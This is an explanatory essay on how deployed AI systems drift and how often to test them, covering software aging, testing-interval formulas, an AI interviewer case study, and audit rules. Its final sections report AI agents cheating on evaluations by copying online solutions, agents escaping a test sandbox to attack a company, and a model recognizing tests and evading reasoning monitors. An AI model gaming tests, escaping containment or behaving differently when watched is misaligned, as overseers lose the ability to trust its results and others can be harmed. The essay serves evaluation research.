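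Models become outdated in this way too. In 2016 an international group of specialists redefined sepsis. A model trained on the older definition could still predict cases that met it as well as ever, while doctors now wanted to predict something slightly different. But obsolescence is usually easier to see than drift. Doctors who read the new guideline know that the old defibrillator is outdated, whereas an outdated model may show its answers on the same screen and with the same confidence as before.

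### Two arguments that software ages

Parnas thought that software ages, even though it doesn't wear out. He imagined a critic objecting that a program is mathematics and mathematics doesn't decay, and replied that this was "true but not really relevant". He thought programs age because their owners fail to adapt them to new needs, as with his program from 1960, or because people who don't understand the original design change them badly, which he called "ignorant surgery".

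After enough changes by people who don't understand its design, nobody understands the program, and each further change becomes slower and riskier. Parnas recalled that early observers had documented cases in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average, so fixing errors increased their total number.

AI systems face the same danger. Over two years, a company's staff might add 200 instructions to its customer-service assistant, each in response to a different complaint, until no one knows which ones still matter. Retraining could be worse, because nobody fully understands how a large neural network works. But this damage grows with the number of changes, not with time or use, so it mainly supports testing after each change. Parnas also based his talk on experience and didn't measure how fast programs age.

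Meir Lehman, who studied how IBM's software grew, put more weight on the world outside the program. His first law, as stated in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996), is that a program people use in the real world "must be continually adapted else it becomes progressively less satisfactory". He explained that programmers build assumptions into a program, and more of those assumptions become false as the world changes. Installing the program also changes the work around it. For example, radiologists may start to look closely only at the scans a tool flags. Lehman warned that a system could run well for some time and then suddenly behave in a way no one had seen before.

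Critics objected to Lehman's use of the word "laws". Some thought the patterns reflected the habits of one company in the 1970s, and others thought the data weren't statistically significant. Lehman conceded that he had at best about 20 data points from five or so systems, and that he had chosen the word partly because of "a strong intuition". A hospital therefore can't use his laws to predict how soon a model will need attention.

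Lehman's argument helps to explain how older models can be worse on average without any wear. Suppose a model depends on 50 assumptions about a hospital, such as which scanners it uses, and each has a 2 percent chance of becoming false in any year. About one will fail each year, so after five years about five will be false. The model gets worse with age, but nobody can predict which assumption will fail next or when. Because Lehman's argument is about a mismatch between software and the world, it supports the view that drift isn't wear.

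### The clock at Dhahran

Some programs do get worse the longer they run. The best-known case is a Patriot missile battery defending an air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War. On February 25, 1991, after running for more than 100 hours, the battery failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), from the US General Accounting Office, blames the way the battery's computer kept time. The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), shows that the computer, which cut the number off at 24 bits, was really using

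0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the clock lost about one second in every million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it was behind by

360,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles an hour, or roughly 1,680 meters a second, so it covers about 575 meters in that time. (GAO's figure is 687 meters, which implies a speed of about 2,000 meters a second.) The radar searched the wrong part of the sky and didn't detect the missile.

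The error grew in proportion to running time, so it was easy to forecast. Israeli data had shown that after 8 hours the radar's search area was off by 20 percent. The system would lose a target when the error reached 50 percent, after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But the Army had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place, and officials assumed that no one would run it for much longer. They warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

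Skeel found that running time was only part of the explanation, though this looks a lot like wear. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time of day. Suppose two pulses are one second apart after 100 hours. If both times are 0.343 seconds behind, the difference between them is still one second, to within a millionth of a second. However, programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion for fast missiles and hadn't used it everywhere it was needed. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and got 1.343 seconds.

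A change to the software created the fault, which became dangerous after hours of use. A short test on a freshly started computer after the change would have found almost nothing wrong. The Army later ran an endurance test, a sensible precaution for any system that runs for days without a restart.

Language models also run on software that ages in this way. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran one model on several kinds of server software for 36 hours at a time. In all six runs, the software slowly used up memory and never released it. The worst leak was 157 kilobytes an hour, which would take about nine months to fill a gigabyte, and users would have noticed almost nothing. The leak rate varied widely even though the model was the same, so the cause was the server software. Parnas regarded such leaks as a separate problem from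 aging, and easier to cure.

### Agents that get worse with use

The closest thing to wear in AI may be the declining memory of an *agent*, a system that carries out tasks over many sessions and keeps notes between them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) put simulated agents through 50 sessions and asked them about facts from earlier ones. The underlying models never learned anything new, but accuracy generally fell over the sessions.

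How accuracy fell depended on the kind of memory. One agent, built on the small model GPT-4o mini, rewrote a running summary after each session, and by the end 88 percent of the test facts had disappeared from it. Another stored every conversation in full, but its accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points because its searches returned similar entries instead of the right one. It increasingly gave facts about someone else and seldom said it didn't know, though the test instructions discouraged "I don't know" as an answer. A user would have had trouble noticing these errors, which makes this a hidden failure.

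Like wear, this decline comes from use, builds up gradually, and can happen at different rates in two copies of the same agent, because they have different memories. It would make sense to test such an agent after a set number of sessions, much as a technician might service a machine after a set number of hours.

Repairing an AI system is less like replacing a worn part, though. At session 30 of 50, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the agents' memory. Compared with keeping the old model, the effect ranged from losing a further 64 percent of the stored facts to gaining 21 percent. Agents that stored everything were hardly affected. The sessions were artificial, so the rates may differ in real use.

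### Testing a model that doesn't wear out

Apart from these agents, few AI systems get worse because people use them, but there is still a case for testing them on a schedule. Scheduled tests are useful mainly because some failures are hidden and no one can predict when they will happen, not because equipment wears out. If a battery always failed after three years, the hospital could replace it after two and a half without testing it. If users noticed every failure immediately, they could report it. If vendors announced every harmful change, the hospital could test then.

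If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, a yearly test that can detect it will find it six months after it begins, on average, and a half-yearly test will find it after three. Technicians measure a defibrillator's shock to catch such faults, whether or not older defibrillators fail more often, and the same reasoning applies to testing a model.

Supporters of continuous monitoring could accept all of this and still see no need for scheduled re-evaluation. Monitoring is meant to catch hidden and unpredictable change, and a control chart can raise an alarm within weeks. Technicians have to test a defibrillator in person because it may not deliver a shock for months, but a busy AI tool produces results to monitor all day.

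For some tools, continuous monitoring leaves little need for periodic testing. A hospital that counts the bleeds missed by its brain-bleed detection tool each week would learn little more from a yearly accuracy test. But when an AI reports normal chest X-rays by itself, there is no radiologist's report to compare with, and a sepsis model changes the outcomes that staff would use to judge it. The monitoring software can also fail without anyone noticing. Periodic testing is therefore most useful for finding failures that neither the monitoring nor the users would detect.

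## How often a deployed system should be tested

Periodic tests are meant to find failures that nobody would otherwise notice. How often to run them depends on how often such failures begin, how much harm they do before a test finds them, and how much a test costs. With rough figures for these, a hospital or company can calculate an interval instead of testing yearly out of custom.

### Faults that begin suddenly

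Take a defibrillator that works until a contact breaks inside it, and then delivers a weak shock until someone tests it. Let *r* be the number of such failures per device per year and *T* the number of years between tests. The chance that a device fails between two tests is about *rT*. The failure can begin at any point in that time, so on average it lasts *T*/2 before the next test finds it. The expected faulty time between two tests is therefore *rT* × *T*/2, and dividing by *T* gives

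share of time faulty and unnoticed ≈ *rT*/2

At 0.02 failures a year and yearly tests, the share is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1 percent. In a hospital group with 400 defibrillators, about four will be faulty on any given day. Testing twice a year would reduce that to about two.

A hospital can also choose the share it will accept and calculate the test interval from that. For a share of no more than 0.5 percent, the longest interval is 2 × 0.005/0.02 = 0.5 years.

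The formula works only when failures are rare compared with tests, but it gives an idea of how often a less stable system would need testing. If a language model developed two hidden faults a year, its developer would have to test it every three or four days to keep the share at 1 percent. Anthropic described six faults in Claude in less than nine months, although users noticed those.

The formula also assumes that every test finds the fault. If each test instead finds it with probability *d*, and misses it only by chance, the fault lasts *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) on average. Improving a weak test can therefore help more than running it more often. A yearly test with a 50% chance of finding a fault leaves it in place for 18 months on average. Running the same test twice as often cuts this to 9 months, but a yearly test that never misses would cut it to 6.

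To find the cheapest interval, let *c* be the cost of a test and *L* the loss from a year of undetected failure. The yearly cost is *c*/*T* for testing plus *LrT*/2 for failures, and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*Lr*))

If a test costs $4,000, a year of undetected failure costs $400,000 and *r* is 0.02, the best interval is one year. Because of the square root, a test that cost a quarter as much would only halve the interval.

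### Systems that drift gradually

Some systems get slightly better or worse each week instead of failing at a single moment, so the last test becomes a poorer guide to their current performance. For these systems, Zhang and Esposito (2026) derive a testing interval in *Reliability of AI Agents*, using the same logic that engineers have used since the 1950s to decide how often a factory should take samples for a control chart.

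They treat an agent's reliability as a number that takes a random step each week. The variance of the weekly step is *q*, the drift rate. After *h* weeks without a test, the variance of the owner's uncertainty has grown by *qh*, so between tests it averages about *qh*/2. A loss weight *k* converts the uncertainty into money, because an owner with outdated information repairs the wrong things or nothing at all. The weekly cost is then

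*c*/*h* + *kqh*/2

and the best interval is

*h* = √(2*c*/(*kq*))

The short formula holds when the error in each test is small compared with the drift between tests. With invented figures of *c* = 4,000, *k* = 10,000 and *q* = 0.008, the best interval is √(8,000/80) = 10 weeks. If the system drifts four times as fast, the best interval falls to 5 weeks.

| Weeks between tests | Weekly cost of testing | Weekly cost of outdated information | Total |
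|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| 20 | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 52 | $77 | $2,080 | $2,157 |

Testing twice or half as often as the best schedule raises the total cost by only a quarter, so a rough estimate of how fast the system drifts is enough. Yearly testing costs 2.7 times as much as the best schedule, and would be the right choice only if the system drifted 27 times more slowly, a test cost 27 times as much, or the loss weight were 27 times smaller.

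The formula also justifies continuous monitoring when tests are nearly free, because the best interval between tests approaches zero as their cost does. Software can count a tool's flags for almost nothing, so counting them every day makes sense, but paying experts to review 300 cases every day is rarely worthwhile.

A hospital may also have too few new cases to test at the intervals the formulas give. The hospital with the brain-bleed tool needs 90 new bleeds to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent. Collecting them would take about nine weeks, so it can run this test several times a year. Detecting a fall to 85 percent takes 320 bleeds, or nearly eight months of cases, so it can run that test only about once a year. It can rerun stored scans as often as it likes, because this requires no new cases.

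### An AI interviewer and its reviewers

To use the drift formula, an owner has to know how fast the system drifts, but few owners have measured this. Zhang and Esposito measured it for Zara, an AI agent that interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Zara conducted between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week from March to September 2026.

From March to August, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about one batch a fortnight. They used a checklist with nine categories, including how quickly Zara replied, how well it structured the conversation and whether the picture froze. They also gave each interview an overall mark from 1 to 10 and flagged critical failures, such as a lost connection or sound out of sync with the picture.

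The average checklist score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the five months, so anyone looking at that average would have concluded that Zara wasn't getting better.

But the reviewers had changed. One person scored recordings in every batch, alone until May 21, when a second reviewer joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. A third scored part of one batch. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's. The second reviewer scored 43 percent of the recordings in the August 10 batch, which lowered its average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Adjusted for the reviewers, Zara's score had risen by 0.48 since May 9, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13.

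Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between the reviewers from changes in the agent because the reviewers' work overlapped. Two people who score interviews from the same fortnight are scoring the same version of Zara, so a consistent gap between their scores comes from the reviewers. After adjusting for this gap, they found that Zara improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. The first reviewer's scores alone also show a clear improvement. The adjustment is approximate because the gap varied from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the study could not have distinguished that from an improvement in Zara.

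A single correction for strictness wouldn't have been enough. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than the first about slow replies, but the two agreed about frozen pictures, probably because a picture either freezes or doesn't. The second reviewer also flagged fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito advise companies to have two reviewers score part of every batch and to keep at least one reviewer the same across all batches. The same applies when a language model does the scoring, because a new version of the model is in effect a new reviewer.

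The overall improvement also concealed a temporary rise in critical failures. Zara's conversations were better structured after micro1 updated it on April 12, but its smoothed rate of critical failures went from 2.8 percent in late March to a peak of 6.3 percent in early May, before falling to 2.5 percent by August. Some of these failures may have been recording faults, because the system could overwrite the first part of an interview when a candidate reconnected.

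The overall mark was also useful because it revealed a problem that the checklist did not cover. In mid-May, reviewers' average mark for an unreleased version of micro1's Zara began to fall, from 8.5 to 3.9 in the worst weeks, while its checklist scores barely changed. The problem never reached the public version, which reviewers scored separately.

Complaints from candidates give some independent evidence for the improvement. Support requests about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to requests about technical problems. Their absolute number didn't fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September.

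### How long a test result stays useful

After each test, the reviewers' scores became a less reliable guide to Zara's current performance. Leaving out the changes that coincided with micro1's three updates, Zhang and Esposito estimated that Zara's score moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week, which gives a drift rate *q* of 0.086² ≈ 0.0074. The largest change around any update was 0.20. They asked how long it would take, without further tests, for the uncertainty to grow that large. If *P* is the variance that remains just after a test, here about 0.003, the time is

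(0.20² − *P*)/*q* = (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

So after about five weeks, micro1 could no longer have told whether Zara had changed as much as it did in its biggest update. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 1 to 21 weeks.

The formula also assumes steady random drift, but Zara's checklist score moved in a few steps. The largest, a rise of 0.34, came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent update. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for that step, they found no sign of drift in the remaining weeks. In this respect Zara was more like the defibrillator with the broken contact, although its sudden change was an improvement. Critical failures changed more gradually.

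Nobody knows what caused the step in May. Staff may have changed a setting kept outside the main code. The supplier of Zara's underlying model may have altered it without changing its name. Or the candidates may have been different, since the share applying for software jobs rose from 17 to 27 percent during the spring. Whatever the cause, a company that tests only after its own updates would have had no recorded update to prompt a test.

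One unexplained step in five months is too little evidence for a general rule, and Zhang and Esposito present the five weeks as specific to this agent and period. They don't calculate a best interval because they don't know how much loss a failed interview causes. The table's invented figures are close to Zara's for the drift rate, which is about the same, and for the cost of review, since micro1 paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or roughly $3,600 a fortnight. With the table's figures, testing every two weeks would be best only if the loss weight were 25 times higher. That is possible, because a failure in the agent can spoil someone's job application.

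### Why a test is worthless without a repair

A test by itself doesn't make a system safer. Zhang and Esposito prove this for their model: if the owner would make the same repairs whatever the result, failures cost the same with or without testing, and the owner has wasted the money spent on the test. "Repair" can include any response that reduces the harm, such as restoring an earlier version or switching the system off. A hospital that can't retrain its brain-bleed tool can still benefit from testing it if someone can withdraw it.

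The value of a test depends on what engineers have time to repair. In one example, an agent has two components, and one of the two is faulty, with equal probability for each. The fault costs 10, and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the engineers have time for | Expected gain without a test | With a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

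If the engineers have time for two repairs, they can repair both components, and the test saves them only one unnecessary repair. If they have time for only one and no test to guide them, they would choose the wrong component half the time. So testing is most useful to a team that can repair some things but not everything.

Micro1 received test results every two weeks but updated Zara's behavior only three times in five months. After the April update, critical failures took weeks to decline. This suggests that micro1 needed faster repairs more than it needed more frequent tests, though it may have preferred to release changes together.

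Slow repairs add to the time a system stays faulty. If a repair takes *D* years after the test, the share of time faulty is about *r*(*T*/2 + *D*). Suppose *r* is 0.02 and the vendor needs six months to supply a corrected model. The system is then faulty 2 percent of the time with yearly tests, and still 1.1 percent with monthly tests. A hospital that switches the tool off as soon as it fails a test avoids most of that exposure, but has to work without the tool until it is repaired.

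The study can't show whether testing improved Zara, because micro1 tested the agent throughout and none of the recorded code changes cites a test result. Zhang and Esposito instead calculate how much of the improvement testing must have caused to cover its cost. In September, micro1 received about 428 fewer complaints about interviews than it would have if those complaints had changed at the same rate as technical complaints since May. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, testing had to cause at least 18 percent of that reduction to cover its cost. But the average reduction from June to September was much smaller, so choosing September makes testing look more worthwhile. The calculation also leaves out the engineers' time.

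### Intervals that rules and policies already set

Most organizations don't calculate a testing interval, because a rule or policy sets it for them. American hospitals have such a rule or policy for their equipment, and radiology departments have the societies' yearly minimum for AI tools.

The EU has a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk, meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers who sign the code agree to do some work on a schedule and some in response to changes.

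CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that a developer must complete the full risk management process before it releases such a model in the EU, and again before a significant update. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, writes that the developer also runs lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout the model's life. The developer repeats the full assessment before it updates the Model Report it gives to the EU's AI Office. BCLP, another law firm, writes in its summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that an assessment is due at least every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt that the developer's safety framework is adequate or that the developer is following it.

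A rule that calls for retesting after "significant" updates can miss some that matter, because a developer often can't tell whether an update is significant until it has tested it. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle, but had to withdraw it within days. This uncertainty is a good reason to run the lighter evaluations on every update.

Developers also set deadlines for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, which is more often than most rules require. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still provides for these reports and has sections on their timing and on external review. According to its change log, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has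 had the power to request an external review since April 29. However, a company could base a new report partly on old results, so a reporting deadline doesn't ensure that every test is repeated.

| System | What is due | When |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital equipment | Inspection and maintenance | On the manufacturer's schedule, or one that the hospital justifies |
| AI tools in radiology | Re-evaluation, as the societies recommend | At least yearly |
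| Hiring tools in New York City | Independent bias audit | Within the year before use |
| General-purpose models under the EU code | Risk assessment | At least yearly, and before a significant update |
| Anthropic's models | Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months under version 3.0 |

The hospital rule is closest to the formulas, because it lets a hospital change the interval when its own failure records support the change. A fixed yearly deadline is easier to remember and enforce, but it applies equally to a system that drifts every month and one that hasn't changed in years.

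### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City has had a legal deadline for testing AI since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. The law covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has given the required notices. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit.

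The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The *impact ratio* for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others. Because the law doesn't require employers to fix the tool, the audit helps only if the result leads the employer, an applicant or a court to act.

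Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits, and by early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because much of this software may fall outside it and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool counts. *Null Compliance* (2024) reported an earlier search that found only 13 different audit reports. Its title refers to the problem that when an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is violating the law or has no tool that the law covers.

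The law did get some employers to repeat their audits, but Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old results. An applicant could see this year's ratio but not whether it had improved. Similarly, a technician who threw away each year's readings could tell whether a defibrillator passed today, but would miss that its output had been falling for three years.

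The city didn't check the audits carefully either. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. The agency had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants usually have no way of knowing that a biased tool rejected them.

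Enforcement may now be getting stricter. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

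One argument for scheduled testing is that a due date makes a missed test obvious, but only to someone who knows that the tool exists and when it was last tested. A hospital's equipment register records both for every defibrillator. New York, by contrast, had no public collection of audits when Gerchick and colleagues did their search, let alone a list of the tools that needed one.

### Test results with an expiry date

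In *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), the independent researcher Srivastava (2026) proposes a way to combine scheduled tests, tests after a change and continuous monitoring. The proposal starts from the idea that a test result has a limited life. The record of each result includes the exact configuration the company tested, a review date, sometimes an expiry date, and a list of the components the result depends on. Someone must review the result when the review date arrives or one of those components changes, whichever comes first.

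R-BED has four kinds of ongoing work. In a calendar review, staff check whether the evidence and the permission to operate are still current. Continuous monitoring checks for signals that cross a set limit. In a scheduled challenge, testers deliberately cause a failure and check whether the safeguards and alarms still work. An event-triggered reassessment follows a change, an incident or an alarm.

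The scheduled challenge is the least familiar of these in AI, and it fills a gap left by the other three. Monitoring can show that no alarm has gone off, but not that the alarm works. Hospital technicians run a similar challenge when they test a ventilator's alarm as well as its airflow.

How often each kind of work happens depends on the system's tier. A system goes into the top tier if its failures could do serious harm *and* its protection has some weakness, such as untested safeguards, outdated evidence or monitoring that might detect a failure too late to prevent the harm.

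| Tier | Automatic check of signals | Review by people | Retest of safeguards | Longest permission to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

Retesting everything after every change would be expensive, so a second table limits the work to the results that a change could affect.

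| How far the result depends on the component | After a patch | After a minor change | After a major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Result no longer valid |
| To some extent | No action | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No action | No action | Review |

Srivastava gives the example of an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A separate program on the company's server is supposed to block any refund above a limit, and the company has decided in advance to accept a failure rate of at most 10 percent in a small trial. Testers force 25 refunds over the limit and the program blocks them all. That isn't enough, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7 percent. After 60 attempts with no failures, that upper bound falls to 6 percent and the safeguard passes. If the company later makes a major change to the model, this result becomes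 invalid and the testers have to start again. A patch to the agent's written instructions requires no new test.

The last rule is risky. Anthropic's instruction to Claude to keep its answers short made Claude's code worse, but many engineers would have called the instruction a patch, and R-BED's default table might then have required no test at all. The table also doesn't account for many small changes that add up, like the 200 instructions that a company might add to its assistant over two years. Srivastava acknowledges this second problem and recommends that each organization set a limit on accumulated changes. The scheduled work in R-BED also provides some protection, since it happens even if engineers have misjudged every change.

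Nobody has tested whether R-BED prevents harm, or whether companies could afford to keep its records. Srivastava offers the intervals as illustrations and expects each organization to justify its own, which it could do by measuring drift. If micro1 put Zara in the third tier, for example, people would review the agent once a quarter, but by Zhang and Esposito's estimate the results would be out of date after about five weeks.

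## What a repeated test can miss

If micro1 tested Zara every five weeks, its results would stay reasonably current. But current results are useful only if the test still measures how well the system works, and a company can keep running a test on schedule for years after the test has stopped measuring that. Clinical engineers rarely have this problem with a defibrillator, because a few measurements, such as shock energy and charging time, cover most of what the device does.

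The technician can also infer what happens between the settings tested. A defibrillator that delivers the right energy at 120, 150 and 200 joules will almost certainly do so at 170, because the same circuits produce every shock. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and found that most established methods depend on a similar inference. Testers need to know a system's limits well enough for a sample to represent everything it might do, though they don't have to list it all. An agent that chooses its own sources and tools has no such limits. If it also keeps a memory, it changes slightly each week, even if nobody modifies it.

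A general-purpose model can also fail a question that is almost the same as one it gets right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple questions in groups of four, with each group testing one skill and only the details changing between questions. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the models failed the same question, and the 18 models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. They got the other three questions wrong in only 11 of 324 attempts. A tester who used only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

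Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims about a system, though not broad ones. The brain-bleed tool does only one task, so testers can learn a lot about it from a few hundred scans. If the same hospital uses a general-purpose assistant to write letters, summarize records and answer questions about drugs, each use needs its own test.

### When the answers leak

Unlike a defibrillator test, a test of an AI model can become less reliable once it is public. If the questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may collect them with the rest of its training data, and the model may then repeat answers that it couldn't have worked out.

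Suppose a company tests a coding assistant on the same 500 tasks every year. In the first year 100 of them have leaked, and the assistant solves all of those and 70 percent of the rest, for a score of 76 percent. A year later 200 have leaked, and the new version solves all of those but only 65 percent of the rest. It has got worse at tasks it hasn't seen, but its score has risen to 79 percent.

Tests can also become too easy. If a model is much more capable than a test requires, it can lose some ability and still get full marks. A hard test can become easy within months. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a small panel got wrong between May and July 2026. By November, the best models were answering 96 to 98 percent of them correctly on a single try.

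Agents may also look up the answers during the test. NIST, the US government's standards agency, examined records of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 computer security tasks. It found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. In another test, SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real bugs in public software. Programmers have already fixed those bugs, so an agent with access to a newer version of the software can copy the fix.

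The UK's AI Security Institute tested five newer models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 14.1 percent of runs (67 of 475), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8 percent. Neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor reading their reasoning reliably revealed the cheating.

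In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to find the answers.

Testers usually keep their questions private to prevent leaks. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of theirs and kept the rest private. This split could also help detect a leak, because scores would probably rise faster on the public questions than on the private ones. But a tester who sends private questions to a model over the internet has to trust the developer not to keep them. To catch cheating during the test, the AI Security Institute has people read the record of each model's actions before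 it publishes a score, which takes much more work than counting right answers.

Keeping test questions private also doesn't help much if the developer trains the model on similar ones. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but that outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

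### Right once or right every time

Most tests give a model one attempt at each question. That is enough to estimate its average accuracy, but a company that relies on a model thousands of times a day also needs to know whether the model will get the same task right every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed Humanity's First Exam to measure this. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

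Each model answered every question six times. If it was right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all right is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from *n*. With six right answers the chance is 1. With five it is 5/15, or one in three, because the wrong answer has to be one of the two left out. The researchers multiplied the chances for the four questions in a group to get the group's consistency score. So a model that gave 23 right answers out of 24 would have an accuracy of 96 percent on that group but a consistency score of only 33 percent.

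| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 answers right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 86 percent on the strictest measure. If their errors had fallen at random, an accuracy of 97 percent would have given about 61 percent (0.97¹⁶). They did better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and a single run will find those failures. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, which a single run can easily miss.

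The researchers chose questions that had already made some model fail, so the scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. When four people tried one question from each group, they got 91 percent right, but nobody tested whether they could get 16 right in a row.

Still, a test that doesn't measure consistency can miss a real decline. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent, while its chance of getting at least one answer right stayed close to 100 percent.

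Testers can address this by asking each question several times and in several versions, though each group in the exam then takes 24 answers instead of one. If a brain-bleed tool always gives the same answer to the same file, running the same scan through it again would reveal nothing, but the hospital could slightly crop or compress some scans and check whether the answers change.

### When a model recognizes a test

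In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognize an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. The company's engineers had written the software to do this, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look different from real work. The model may then behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

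OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the report it published with the model, lists the model's awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its alignment tests. The problem seems to have grown. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's findings that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

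This could make a repeated test misleading even if the questions never leak. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the cases that it takes for tests and 5 percent of the others. If it recognizes 80 percent of test cases, the tester measures a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

If the model mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests, the rate in real use is 4.6 percent. If the next version recognizes 95 percent of test cases and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls by a third, to 1.2 percent. The model appears safer, but its behavior in real use hasn't changed.

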